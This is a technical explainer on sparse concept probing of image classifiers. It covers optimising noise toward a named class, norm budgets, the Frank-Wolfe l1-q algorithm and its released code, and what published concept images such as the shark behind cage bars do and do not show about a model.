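# Sparse concept probing of vision models: optimising images toward named classes, and what the images show

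## Optimising an image toward a named class

Sparse concept probing is a method for inspecting an image classifier, a model that assigns labels to pictures. It starts from an image of random noise and changes a limited share of the pixel values at each step until the classifier responds strongly to a label chosen beforehand, called the named class. Researchers use the resulting picture, called the concept image, to see what the classifier has learned about that class. Jay Roberts and Theodoros Tsiligkaridis of MIT Lincoln Laboratory introduced the method in *Controllably Sparse Perturbations of Robust Classifiers for Explaining Predictions* (2021), and the laboratory later published software for it with a tutorial, *Concept Probing Using Sparse Perturbations* (2023). The method is a form of activation maximisation, which means changing an input to raise the response of a chosen part of a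 network.

Suppose someone optimises an image toward "white shark" and gets a grey, finned shape behind vertical bars, like those of a diver's cage. The model may treat cages as a sign of sharks. Its training photographs may have contained many cages, or the bars may come more from the way the optimiser built the image.

### From pixels to class scores

A typical classifier in this literature takes a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels with three values per pixel, which makes 150,528 numbers. Most of the models learned from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose standard version has 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. The network passes the numbers through many layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions, and the last layer produces one number per class. This is the class score, or logit. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities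 that add up to one. If S is the score of the named class and Sₖ the score of class k, the probability of the named class is

P = exp(S) / Σₖ exp(Sₖ).

To raise the shark score, an optimiser needs to know which of the 150,528 values to change, and in which direction. For a linear model the weights give the answer. If S(I) = w·I + b, a small increase in a pixel value with weight 2 raises the score by twice that amount, and a pixel value with weight 0 makes no difference. A deep network is not linear, but close to any particular image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixel values. Together they form the input gradient. Backpropagation, the procedure that supplies gradients during training, computes it in a single backward pass. Training uses gradients to adjust the network's weights; activation maximisation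 freezes the weights and adjusts the image:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + η · ∂S(xₜ)/∂xₜ,

where η is the step size. The approximation holds only nearby, so the optimiser recomputes the gradient after every step.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied this idea to an ImageNet classifier. They looked for the image that maximises

S(I) − λ‖I‖₂²,

the class score minus a penalty. The term ‖I‖₂² is the sum of the squared pixel values, and λ sets how heavily it counts. Without some such term, little stops the optimiser from making the same pattern ever more intense. Their network was weak by present standards (its first guess was wrong on 39.7% of validation photographs), but the penalty is still in use: *SALVE* (2025) applies it when optimising images toward features inside a network.

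Simonyan and colleagues maximised the class score rather than the probability because an optimiser can raise a probability by lowering the other classes' scores. For example, if three classes have scores of 2 for white shark, 1 for tiger shark and 0 for coral reef, the probability of white shark is 0.67. Lowering the other two scores to −2 and −3 raises that probability to 0.98, although the white shark score has not changed. They also tried optimising the probability, and the results were less visually prominent.

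Their explanation may be incomplete. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert also got better images from scores in *Feature Visualization* (2017), but suggested that softmax might simply be hard to optimise through. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune give a reason to think so in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019). The gradient of the probability contains the probability itself as a multiplier, so it nearly vanishes on a noise image, where the probability of "white shark" is tiny. Taking the logarithm removes the multiplier. Optimising the raw score also has a drawback, because an image optimised for "hartebeest" will probably score highly for "impala" as well. The choice of objective matters here because Roberts and Tsiligkaridis minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is −log P. That loss can fall because the shark score rises, because the other 999 scores fall, or both.

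An image can also be optimised toward any phrase instead of a class label. CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, makes this possible because its image and text encoders map into the same vector space. *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024) starts from noise and maximises the cosine similarity between the image's vector and the phrase's. The target can also be a direction learned inside a network. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) fitted linear classifiers to the internal activations of a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, using 50 photographs that contained a concept and 50 that did not. They then optimised noise toward the resulting directions.

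The name of a trained direction is less reliable than that of a class score, which at least comes from the training labels. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also fitted classifiers with no examples of the concept, using photographs that an earlier classifier had mistaken for it. These still detected the concept with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for ordinary classifiers. The image for an ordinary "car" direction showed road and vegetation.

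### Norms, budgets and adversarial examples

The starting image is x, and the perturbation δ is the change added to it. A norm measures the size of δ. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change. For an image with four pixel values, two perturbations might have the following norms.

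| Perturbation | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0) | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

A budget, written ε, is the largest norm a perturbation may have. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 allows both of these perturbations. An ℓ1 budget of 0.7 allows the concentrated one and excludes the spread-out one, while an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 does the reverse. So the choice of norm favours either a few strong marks or a faint change everywhere, whatever the model has learned.

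When changes to the image are kept small, the same kind of optimisation produces adversarial examples, which look unchanged to a person but which the model classifies differently. This works largely because many tiny changes add up. If the gradient has an average magnitude of 0.001 and the optimiser shifts every pixel value by 0.01 in the helpful direction, each shift adds an average of 0.00001 to the score. All 150,528 shifts together add about 1.5, more than the gap between the two sharks in the example above.

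Large models trained on web-scale data have the same weakness. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, tested a CLIP model on judging which of two pictures is more like a third. Its accuracy fell from 85.1% to 0.0% when they changed each pixel value by at most 4/255.

Adversarial training is the standard defence. For each training image, the procedure searches within the budget for the perturbation that most increases the loss, and then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss on that worst case:

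minimise over θ the average of max L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here f is the network, y is the correct label and L is the loss. A model trained this way is called robust, and one trained in the ordinary way is called standard. Two adversarially fine-tuned versions of CLIP kept 71.8% and 79.1% accuracy under the attack that reduced the original's accuracy to zero.

### Why the first result is usually noise

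Probing allows large changes to the image, so they are plainly visible. Without further constraints, though, optimisation on a standard model still tends to produce speckle and fine checkerboards that the classifier scores as a shark but no person would recognise as one. Engineers call these patterns high-frequency because the values change sharply from one pixel to the next.

The noise seems to have several causes. The optimiser can adjust each pixel separately, and the score does not reward agreement between neighbours. Olah and colleagues also point to layers that skip or merge neighbouring positions, which leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient, though they say they do not fully understand the effect. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) adds that networks use fine texture that people do not notice. The noisy images therefore solve the optimisation problem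 as posed, but people cannot interpret them.

One remedy is an image prior, which is any constraint, penalty or image encoding that favours some images over others regardless of the model. Researchers have blurred the image between steps, penalised differences between neighbouring pixels, and randomly shifted or rotated the image so that only patterns that withstand these changes remain. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025), Fort and Whitaker got noise when they optimised pixels directly toward a CLIP text vector. When they built the image as a sum of layers, from a single pixel up to 224 × 224, and added random shifts and noise, they obtained recognisable volcanoes and street scenes without retraining any model. Croce and colleagues instead changed the model. Without the extra priors, the same optimisation gave mainly noise with standard CLIP and recognisable subjects with the robust versions.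 *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) still needs four separate techniques to suppress high-frequency noise.

Nguyen and colleagues warn that a powerful prior makes it unclear whether a visible feature comes from the prior or from the network. Blurring is unlikely to produce a cage, but an image generator trained on photographs could produce one without any contribution from the classifier.

### From the 2013 objective to sparse perturbations

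After Simonyan and colleagues, researchers largely worked on better priors. By 2017, Olah and colleagues were optimising the image as a set of spatial frequencies with decorrelated colours, and jittering, scaling and rotating it at each of 2,560 steps. Roberts and Tsiligkaridis instead relied on a robust model and a budget, without smoothing. They built on earlier work that had generated images from a single robust classifier.

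They wanted sparse changes because ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets produce dense ones, and a viewer cannot easily tell which of those matter. Their method was meant to explain individual mistakes as well as whole classes. A small budget keeps a photograph intact and alters a few details, while a larger one lets entire features appear. An ℓ1 budget favours concentrated changes, but the straightforward algorithm alters at most one pixel value per step, which is far too slow at full resolution. Their ℓ1-q perturbation alters a chosen fraction of the values at once, those with the largest gradients. Sparsity is therefore also an image prior, and a localised feature in the result is partly an effect of the optimisation method.

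### Four claims about a shark behind bars

A reader could take the picture of the shark and the cage bars as support for any of four claims, each of which needs different evidence.

The score claim is that this image raises the "white shark" score. It is false if the finished picture scores no higher than the starting noise. A falling loss is not conclusive evidence that the score rose, because the other classes' scores may have fallen instead. The displayed picture should be scored separately, because MIT's tutorial code clips pixel values to the displayable range when it plots the result, and clipping can change the score. The score claim covers only the picture as a whole. Testing whether the bars contribute would require painting them out and scoring the picture again.

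The dataset claim is that the bars reflect a regularity or bias in the training images. Counting would refute it if cages turned out to be no more common in the white-shark photographs than elsewhere. In *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022) describe a version of this case. Optimising a photograph of a coral reef toward "tiger shark" produced a shark, while optimising it toward "white shark" produced a grid. They found parts of diving cages in many of the white-shark training photographs.

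That finding does not establish the use claim, that the model relies on cages when it classifies ordinary photographs. A network can learn from many pictures of cages and still give the cages little weight. The claim is false if adding or removing a cage in real photographs does not change the shark score. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) devised a demanding test of this kind in *Spurious Features Everywhere*. They call a feature spurious if it accompanies a class without being part of it and the classifier has learned it, and harmful if it makes the classifier predict the class when no object of that class is present. For each of 100 classes, they collected 75 real photographs that showed the feature without the class object, which for the shark would mean cages with no shark. They then measured how well a model's class probability separated these from photographs of the class, with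 1 as a perfect score. A robust ResNet-50 scored 0.630, and a vision transformer trained on a larger version of ImageNet scored 0.931. The gap probably overstates the difference between the models, because the test photographs were selected using the errors of four classifiers, one of which was the robust ResNet-50.

Reliance on a feature is therefore specific to a model. Boreiko and colleagues directly showed a model's reliance on a watermark. Of 1,300 training photographs of Granny Smith apples, 90 carried a watermark, and 53 of those came from one picture agency. When they added that agency's watermark to the test photographs, the share of a standard ResNet-50's "granny smith" predictions that were correct fell from 90.3% to 53.2%. For sharks, newer models may rely on other cues. *SpurLens* (2025) tested models that handle both images and text, and the cue with the largest measured effect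 for great white sharks was a boat in Qwen2-VL and fish in GPT-4o-mini. A language model had proposed the candidate cues, so this is only weak evidence that cages do not matter to these models.

The strongest claim, the concept claim, is that the image shows the model's representation of the class as a whole. Simonyan and colleagues came close to making it when they described their pictures as visualising "the notion of the class". The claim is false if the model gives equally high scores to photographs that share almost nothing with the picture, such as one of a shark leaping clear of the water with no dive cage in view. Olah and colleagues found the same difficulty with single units inside a network. One optimised image suggested that a unit detected the tops of dogs' heads, but a more varied set, checked against real photographs, suggested that it mostly detected fur texture. In Roberts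 and Tsiligkaridis's images for the white shark class, the same model produced what looks like a dive cage under an ℓ2 budget, but a fin and a black-and-white body under the sparse one.

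## The sparse algorithm, step by step

Roberts and Tsiligkaridis got the white shark behind bars and the white shark without them from the same network, so the difference comes from how they ran the optimisation. They stated the problem in the same form for both:

minimise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

Here y is the named class and L is the cross-entropy loss, −log P. The dense images use p = 2, while the sparse ones use p = 1 and a modified algorithm.

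The gradient of the loss determines which pixel values a step changes. Differentiating −log P gives

−∇L = (1 − P) · (∇S − Σ rₖ∇Sₖ),

where S is the score of the named class, the sum runs over the other classes, and rₖ is class k's share of the probability that does not go to the named class. A step therefore raises the named class's score relative to a weighted average of its competitors, and the likeliest competitors count most. Suppose the network gives almost all its probability to white shark and tiger shark. A pixel value that raises both scores equally then has a gradient close to zero, so the optimiser favours whatever separates the two sharks over what they share.

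### Staying inside the budget

An ordinary gradient step can take the perturbation over its budget. Projected gradient descent, the usual method in work on adversarial examples, moves the perturbation back to the nearest allowed point after each step. Roberts and Tsiligkaridis instead used Frank-Wolfe, a method from 1956, because projected gradient descent needs careful tuning of the step size and because finding the nearest point of an ℓ1 ball (the set of all perturbations within an ℓ1 budget) takes some work.

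At step k, Frank-Wolfe computes the gradient g of the loss at the current perturbation δₖ and treats the loss as if it were linear. It finds the allowed perturbation s that would be best if that were true, and moves part of the way toward it:

s = the minimiser of g·s subject to ‖s‖ₚ ≤ ε,

δₖ₊₁ = (1 − γₖ)δₖ + γₖs,

where the weight γₖ lies between 0 and 1. Both δₖ and s are within the budget. The ball is convex, which means that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, so the weighted average is within the budget too and needs no correction.

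The length of the gradient has no effect on this step, because multiplying g by any positive number leaves s unchanged and the schedule fixes γₖ in advance. Frank-Wolfe therefore takes the same steps for P as for log P, apart from rounding errors, even on a noise image where the gradient of P nearly vanishes. The factor (1 − P) in the formula above drops out for the same reason. When the network is already 99.9% certain of "white shark", an ordinary gradient step would be tiny, but Frank-Wolfe still selects an s that uses the whole budget to favour "white shark" over the remaining competing classes.

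For convex functions, which have no local dips to get stuck in, *Revisiting Frank-Wolfe* (Jaggi, 2013) showed that with γₖ = 2/(k + 2) the loss after k steps exceeds the minimum by at most 2C/(k + 2), where C measures how far the function departs from a straight line over the allowed region. The quantity g·(δₖ − s), which takes almost no extra computation, also gives an upper limit on the remaining error. Neither result carries over to a deep network, whose loss is not convex in the pixel values. Different starting images can lead to different concept images, none of which is guaranteed to be the best. Because their algorithm is deterministic, Roberts and Tsiligkaridis drew a new noise image to start from whenever they wanted a new picture.

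### One linear model, four pictures

The norm affects the algorithm only through the choice of s. A linear model isolates that choice because its gradient is the same everywhere, so a single Frank-Wolfe step with γ = 1 reaches the optimum. An example is an image with four pixel values, a class score with weights (3, −2, 1, 0), and a budget of 1.

| Constraint | Best perturbation | Rise in score |
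|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 3 |
| ℓ2 | (0.80, −0.53, 0.27, 0) | 3.74 |
| ℓ∞ | (1, −1, 1, 0) | 6 |
| ℓ1-q, keeping the top two | (0.5, −0.5, 0, 0) | 2.5 |

Under ℓ1, the limit applies to the total change across all values, so the whole change goes to the value with the largest weight. Under ℓ∞, the limit applies to each value separately, so every value that affects the score moves to the limit. The fourth value has no effect on the score, and leaving it unchanged is a convention. Under ℓ2, the changes are proportional to the weights. Jaggi gives one formula for all three cases, in which the size of each change is proportional to |gᵢ|ʳ⁻¹, where 1/p + 1/r = 1. The exponent is 1 for p = 2 and 0 for p = ∞, which makes all the changes equal in size. As p approaches 1, the exponent grows without limit and the change concentrates on the value with the largest gradient.

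The comments in MIT's *Source code for rai_toolbox.optim.frank_wolfe* (2023), the file containing the toolbox's optimisers, include a smaller version of this comparison. For a loss with gradient (1, 2) and a budget of 1.8, the ℓ1 optimiser returns (0, −1.8), the ℓ2 optimiser about (−0.80, −1.61) and the ℓ∞ optimiser (−1.8, −1.8). The signs are negative because the optimisers lower the loss.

All four pictures in the table come from one model with known weights, so we can check what each would lead a viewer to believe. The ℓ1 picture leaves out the second value, although its weight is two-thirds of the first value's. The ℓ∞ picture gives the third value the same prominence as the first, which has three times its weight. The ℓ1-q picture makes the first two values look equally important and omits the third. A blank area in a sparse concept image is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores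 that area, since it may only have ranked below the cut-off.

### From one value to thousands

On a real network the gradient changes after each step, so the exact ℓ1 algorithm can choose a different value each time. As Jaggi notes, it still adds at most one new value per step. This helps when the aim is a solution with few non-zero entries, but in concept probing 45 steps would alter at most 45 of the image's 150,528 values, or 0.03%.

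Roberts and Tsiligkaridis give this slowness as the reason for their modification, but a budget large enough to draw a visible object is also far too large for a single pixel value. With the tutorial's budget of 7,760, the first exact step would change one value by 7,760, while the displayable range runs only from 0 to 1. Even if 45 equally weighted steps chose 45 different values, each value would end up about 172 from its starting point.

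The ℓ1-q step spreads the change out. It ranks all the pixel values by the absolute size of their gradients and keeps the top m. It then discards the sizes, retains only the signs, and divides the budget equally:

sᵢ = −(ε/m) · sign(gᵢ) for the m selected values, and 0 for the rest.

MIT's documentation page for the sparse optimiser, *rai_toolbox.optim.L1qFrankWolfe*, gives a small example with a starting point of (1, 1, 1), a gradient of (0, 1, 2) and a budget of 1.8. The optimiser keeps the top 70% of the entries, here two of the three, and the result is (0, −0.9, −0.9). The second and third entries move by the same amount, although the third has twice the gradient.

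MIT's *rai_toolbox.optim.L1qNormedGradientOptim* uses the same operation without Frank-Wolfe, to rescale the gradient for an ordinary descent step. The same numbers then give (1, 0.1, 0.1), because ordinary descent subtracts 0.9 from the starting values. The Frank-Wolfe version discarded the starting values because its first step has a weight of 1.

The ℓ1-q step only approximately solves the ℓ1 problem. In the linear example it raises the score by 2.5, while the exact step raises it by 3. But it exactly solves a slightly different problem, in which the ℓ1 norm may not exceed ε and no single value may change by more than ε/m. The best solution to that problem changes the value with the largest gradient by ε/m, then the next largest, and so on until the total change reaches ε after exactly m values, which is what the ℓ1-q step does. The sparse images therefore result from two limits, one on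 the total change and one on the change to any single value. The fraction of values kept sets the second limit, so keeping more values makes the marks fainter and more widespread.

The idea of keeping a top fraction comes from an earlier adversarial attack. Roberts and Tsiligkaridis simplified the idea, and they note that their version changes the loss less aggressively. They generated each image in under a second, using a ResNet-50 and two Nvidia V100 processors.

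The algorithm selects individual colour values, three per pixel, although the paper describes it as selecting pixels. MIT's *Source code for rai_toolbox.optim.optimizer* (2023) confirms that the default setting ranks all the values of an image together, across positions and colours. A step can therefore raise a pixel's red value without changing its green or blue, which tints the pixel instead of brightening it. The ranking doesn't favour neighbouring values, so if the selected values form a wing or a fin, that arrangement comes from the gradient.

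### How the steps add up

The final image is an average of many such steps. The software sets the weight of each one by

γₖ = c / (c + k), with k counted from 0,

where c is the setting called lr, for learning rate. The first weight is always 1. With c = 1 the weights continue 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, and the result after K steps is the plain average of the K perturbations that the steps selected. With c = 2, the default in the toolbox and the schedule in Jaggi's analysis, later steps count for more. In a run of 45 steps, the last then has 45 times the weight of the first.

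For example, suppose the image has four values, the budget is 1, and each step keeps two values. The first step selects (0.5, −0.5, 0, 0). The gradient then changes, and the second step selects (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0). The average is (0.5, −0.25, 0.25, 0) with c = 1 and about (0.5, −0.17, 0.33, 0) with c = 2. Each step changed two values, but the result has three changed values, and the largest change is to the value that both steps selected. If the second step had moved the first value down instead of up, its two changes would have cancelled under c = 1, leaving part of the budget unused.

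So the strength of a mark in the final image mainly reflects how often its gradient was selected and how consistently it pointed in one direction. A value that ranked first in every step changes by the same amount as one that only just qualified in every step. Averaging also gives weight to gradients from early in the run. With c = 1, a step taken on pure noise counts as much as one taken when the image already shows a recognisable bird.

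### The tutorial's settings

MIT's tutorial uses a budget of 7,760, q = 0.975, 45 steps and lr = 1. The budget is close to 20 × 224√3. Roberts and Tsiligkaridis used the same form with a larger multiplier. The tutorial's budget would be enough to move 7,760 values, about 5% of the image, across the full 0-to-1 range, or to move every value by about 0.05.

In the toolbox, q is the percentile below which the optimiser drops gradients. At q = 0.975, it keeps the top 2.5%, or about 3,763 values. These values belong to between 2.5% and 7.5% of the pixels, depending on how often all three colour values of a pixel are selected together. Each selected value gets an equal share of the budget, 7,760/3,763 ≈ 2.06, or about twice the full pixel range. Averaging over 45 steps then reduces this amount.

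| Times selected, always in the same direction | Change in the final image |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 11 | 0.50 |
| 22 | 1.01 |
| 45 | 2.06 |

A single selection is hard to see against the noise in the starting image. The tutorial fills that image with normally distributed random numbers, then shifts and rescales them so that the smallest is 0 and the largest is 1. With this many numbers, the standard deviation after rescaling is roughly 0.11, more than twice the change from a single selection. Eleven selections can move a mid-grey value to the edge of the range.

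The settings alone do not make the finished perturbation sparse. Over 45 steps the optimiser makes 45 × 3,763 = 169,335 selections, more than the number of values in the image. If it never repeated a selection, it would change every value after 40 steps. If it selected at random, about 32% would remain unchanged. The result can be more concentrated than that only if the optimiser keeps selecting the same values. Neither the tutorial nor Roberts and Tsiligkaridis report how many values changed by the end of a run, which would show how far this happened. An image can look sparse even when many values have changed, because those selected repeatedly stand out against many faint changes.

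These figures treat q as fixed, but the tutorial varies it by setting a further parameter, dq, to 0.05. According to MIT's documentation, each step then draws a new cut-off from a uniform distribution between q − dq and q + dq, with both ends kept within 0 and 1. Here q + dq would be 1.025, so the interval runs from 0.925 to 1. The average cut-off is then 0.9625, and an average step keeps about 5,645 values instead of 3,763.

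The random cut-off also changes how far each selected value moves. A step with a cut-off of 0.93 keeps about 10,500 values and moves each by 0.74. A step with a cut-off of 0.999 keeps about 150 and moves each by more than 50. After averaging, that is a move of over 1, so a single selection is enough to push a value across the whole pixel range. On average, between one and two steps in a run of 45 have a cut-off high enough for a single selection to move a value by at least half the range. Some isolated bright or dark dots in a concept image may therefore come from an unusually high cut-off rather than from anything the network consistently responds to.

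That calculation assumes the software shortens the interval. In the examples in MIT's *rai_toolbox.optim.TopQGradientOptimizer*, a cut-off of 0 keeps every gradient and a cut-off of 1 keeps none. If the software instead drew from the full interval and lowered any cut-off above 1 to 1, a quarter of the steps would keep no gradients and only fade the existing perturbation.

The tutorial chooses its cut-offs at random and sets no random seed, so two runs from the same noise image toward the same class can differ. It uses one noise image for all its classes and for both the robust and the standard network, which removes one source of variation from that comparison.

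### The printed algorithm and the released code

The pseudocode in the 2021 paper differs from the MIT code in more than notation, and implementing it exactly as printed would not produce concept images.

| | Printed pseudocode | Released code |
|---|---|---|
| Update | δ + (1 − γ)s | (1 − γ)δ + γs |
| ℓ1 norm of each s | 1 | ε |
| Effect on the loss for the named class | raises it | lowers it |
| Meaning of q | share of values to keep | percentile below which to drop them |

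The pseudocode lists the budget ε as an input but never uses it. Each s has an ℓ1 norm of 1, and because γ = 1 at the start, the first step adds nothing. With c = 1, thirty steps change the image by at most 26 in ℓ1 norm, whereas Roberts and Tsiligkaridis give their sparse budget as 13,579. Even if all of that change went to the same 3,763 values, each would move by about 0.007, which is less than two of the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary display. A larger c makes the total change even smaller.

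The printed update also adds each new step to the old perturbation without shrinking the old one, so with enough steps it would exceed any budget. Frank-Wolfe stays within its budget by taking a convex combination, or weighted average, of the old perturbation and the new step.

The pseudocode also has a sign error. It steps along the gradient of the loss, which makes the named class less likely. That would be correct for an adversarial attack that moves an image away from its true label, but the paper's stated problem is to minimise the loss for the target, so the step should be subtracted, as it is in the released code.

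The published images show large and recognisable features, so the experiments almost certainly used code closer to the later release than to the pseudocode. The two meanings of q are easy to confuse when moving between the two versions. Entering the tutorial's 0.975 into the pseudocode would keep 97.5% of the values, about 146,765, making the result almost completely dense.

The published sparse images also can't be reproduced from the paper alone, because Roberts and Tsiligkaridis report 30 steps and the budget but no q for their concept images. Each step moved a selected value by about 3.6 if they kept 2.5% of the values, or by about 0.9 if they kept 10%. These settings could give noticeably different pictures of the same class. The tutorial's q doesn't establish which they used, since it was published two years later with a different budget and number of steps.

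### How the sparse and dense budgets compare

For their dense images Roberts and Tsiligkaridis set an ℓ2 budget of ε₂ = 35. For the sparse ones they set

ε₁ = ε₂ × 224√3 ≈ 13,579,

and explained that this makes the corners of the ℓ1 ball intersect the ℓ2 ball. The number 224√3 is the square root of 150,528, or about 388. It makes the faces of the ℓ1 ball touch the ℓ2 ball, while the corners lie far outside.

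With two pixel values, an ℓ2 budget of 1 allows every point inside a circle of radius 1. The corresponding ℓ1 budget of √2 allows every point inside a diamond with corners at (±1.41, 0) and (0, ±1.41). The corners are outside the circle, and the sides touch it only at their midpoints, such as (0.71, 0.71), so the diamond encloses the whole circle.

The same holds for any number n of values, because

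‖δ‖₁ ≤ √n · ‖δ‖₂.

Every perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of at most 35 therefore has an ℓ1 norm of at most 13,579. The surfaces of the ℓ1 and ℓ2 balls meet only where all the changes have the same size, about 0.09 per value. At a corner of the ℓ1 ball, the whole budget goes to one value, so the ℓ2 norm is also 13,579, which is 388 times the dense budget. For the corners to touch the ℓ2 ball, the sparse budget would have to be 35, which is enough to change only 35 values across their full range.

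The sparse optimiser could thus reach nearly every perturbation available to the dense one, and many more. It could not reach those that concentrate a very large change on one value, because the ℓ1-q step limits the change to each value to ε₁/m. If the step kept 2.5% of the values, that limit was about 3.6, well beyond the range of a displayable pixel, so the exception hardly matters for images. One ℓ1-q step with those settings has an ℓ2 norm of about 221, more than six times the dense budget. Averaging over steps that select different values lowers the norm by an amount that depends on how much the selections overlap.

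This complicates the comparison between the cage and the fin. Sparsity may explain why the bars disappeared, but so may the larger budget, which allows a more complete body. Roberts and Tsiligkaridis report neither the ℓ2 norms of the final perturbations nor the class scores they reached, and either would help distinguish these explanations. A better-controlled comparison would stop both optimisations at the same ℓ2 norm or the same score.

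The budgets are also large compared with those used in training. The robust network in the MIT tutorial was trained on perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of at most 3. By the inequality above, any perturbation that uses the tutorial's whole ℓ1 budget has an ℓ2 norm of at least 20. Concept probing also starts from noise instead of a photograph. Robustness may still contribute to the pictures, but training did not expose the network to these conditions.

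### The image on the screen and the image the network scored

None of the constraints so far keeps pixel values between 0 and 1, the displayable range. MIT's *Source code for rai_toolbox.perturbations.solvers* (2023) contains the function that runs the loop. At each step, the function adds the perturbation to the noise, passes the sum through the network, computes the cross-entropy loss, backpropagates to get the gradient and calls the optimiser. After the last step, it computes the loss once more and returns it with the image. It never restricts the image to the displayable range.

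Only the tutorial's plotting line clips values, setting those below 0 to 0 and those above 1 to 1. If a value starts at 0.5 and the optimiser selects and increases it in all 45 steps, with q fixed at 0.975, it finishes at 2.56 but looks the same as 1 on the screen.

In the linear model, the first weight is 3, so a value of 2.56 contributes 7.68 to the score, but only 3 after it is clipped to 1. A large part of the score can therefore come from intensities that no viewer sees. On a deep network, clipping could raise or lower the score, and its effect depends on how many values left the range. The values that the optimiser selected most often are the most likely to leave the range, and they also form the strongest marks in the picture.

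The tutorial gives no number for checking this. The function returns the final loss, but the tutorial discards it, and that loss would be for the unclipped image anyway. The tutorial also turns off use_best, an option that keeps the image with the lowest loss in the run. Frank-Wolfe with preset weights does not check whether each step lowers the loss, so the last image may be worse than an earlier one.

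The check takes a few lines of code, which clip a copy of the finished image, pass it through the network, and compare its class score with those of the unclipped image and the original noise. The copy is necessary because the tutorial's clipping command changes data in place, so when the computation runs on a CPU instead of a graphics card, plotting the image also overwrites the optimised image. Anyone who scored the images after plotting would then score the clipped image twice and find no difference.

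## Published concept images and what their makers read in them

Most published concept images are demonstrations. A researcher optimises an image toward a class, recognises something in the result, and proposes what the model may have learned. Like medical case reports, which describe one or a few patients, these demonstrations can reveal something previously unknown, but they cannot show how common it is or what causes it.

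### Four classes from one robust network

Roberts and Tsiligkaridis made their 2021 pictures with a publicly available ResNet-50, adversarially trained on ImageNet to resist ℓ2 attacks. They described the task as asking the model to draw a class on a "blank" image, although the starting images were random noise. They chose four classes and ran 30 steps per picture, with both the sparse constraint and the dense ℓ2 one.

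| Class | Sparse pictures | Dense pictures | Their reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay | Blue colour, wing stripes | Blue colour, wing stripes | The model has learned what distinguishes jays from other common birds |
| Rhinoceros beetle | Horn | Horn | The model has learned the distinctive horn |
| White shark | Fin, black-and-white body | What looks like a dive cage | The class may be biased toward views from behind a cage |
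| Mushroom | Whole mushrooms with caps and stems | Mostly gill texture, diffuse colours | The model has learned structures such as gills as well as the overall shape |

Roberts and Tsiligkaridis report no class scores, so all four readings assume the score claim. The jay and beetle readings are closest to use claims, because a model that distinguishes jays by their wing stripes must rely on the stripes. The cross-entropy loss gives this some support, since it favours whatever separates the named class from its most likely competitors. But the competitors during a run are the classes that the unfinished image resembles, and these may differ from the classes that the model confuses with real jays.

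A direct test would be to blur the wing stripes in photographs of jays and check whether the class score falls. For the beetle, photographs of females provide a natural test, because in most species only males have large horns. A model that relies on the horn should give these photographs lower scores, although females also differ from males in other ways.

Roberts and Tsiligkaridis call blue the correct colour for a jay, but the Eurasian jay is mostly pinkish brown with a small blue patch on each wing. The blue in the pictures may therefore reflect which species are most common in the training photographs. Roberts and Tsiligkaridis explicitly attribute the cage to the dataset.

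The mushroom reading comes closest to the concept claim, because it combines two dissimilar pictures into one account of what the model has learned about mushrooms. The constraint may explain part of the difference between the pictures. An ℓ2 budget favours changes spread across the whole image, and a gill texture can fill that space. This would explain why gills dominate the dense pictures, but not why the network responds to gills.

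When the sparse and dense versions agreed, as they did for the jay and the beetle, Roberts and Tsiligkaridis took this as evidence that the model had learned the feature. They drew a separate conclusion from each version when the two disagreed. They did not say what result would have counted against a reading, and it is not obvious what would have.

The researchers describe the examples as "minimally curated" and the effect as quite generic. Both descriptions may be accurate, but the researchers do not report how many noise images they tried, how many pictures they set aside or how often the cage appeared. They also do not report looking at the training photographs or considering other explanations, such as the much larger sparse budget. They knew the named class when they interpreted each picture.

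The same paper makes another claim about a dataset, this time by optimising a photograph instead of noise. The network had misclassified a mosque, and optimising the photograph toward the correct label seemed to add a minaret to the dome. Roberts and Tsiligkaridis suggest that the mosques in the dataset may be biased toward having minarets. Many real mosques have minarets, however, so a dataset full of them could be representative. Counting minarets in the training photographs would show how common they are in the dataset, but calling this a bias also requires some idea of how common they are on mosques elsewhere.

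### Checking for cages

Counting cages in the training photographs would test the cage interpretation's claim about the dataset, and comparing class scores for real photographs with and without cages would test its claim that the model uses cages to recognise the class.

Boreiko and colleagues partly carried out the first check a year later. Besides the grid on a coral reef, they compared three shark classes and found that grids appeared very often for "white shark" but not for "tiger shark" or "hammerhead". An optimiser with a general tendency to draw bars should have drawn them for all three. They also inspected the training photographs but gave no count of the cages. Their network was a fine-tuned version of a robust ResNet-50 from the same public collection that Roberts and Tsiligkaridis used, so the agreement between the two studies is weak evidence about other kinds of model.

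*Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022), from the same research group, reports a similar feature for white sharks using a method that relies on an image generator. The text-like marks for "granny smith" were less general, appearing with a robust ResNet-50 but not with two newer networks pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet. The paper suggests that this pretraining may have weakened the feature, but does not settle the question.

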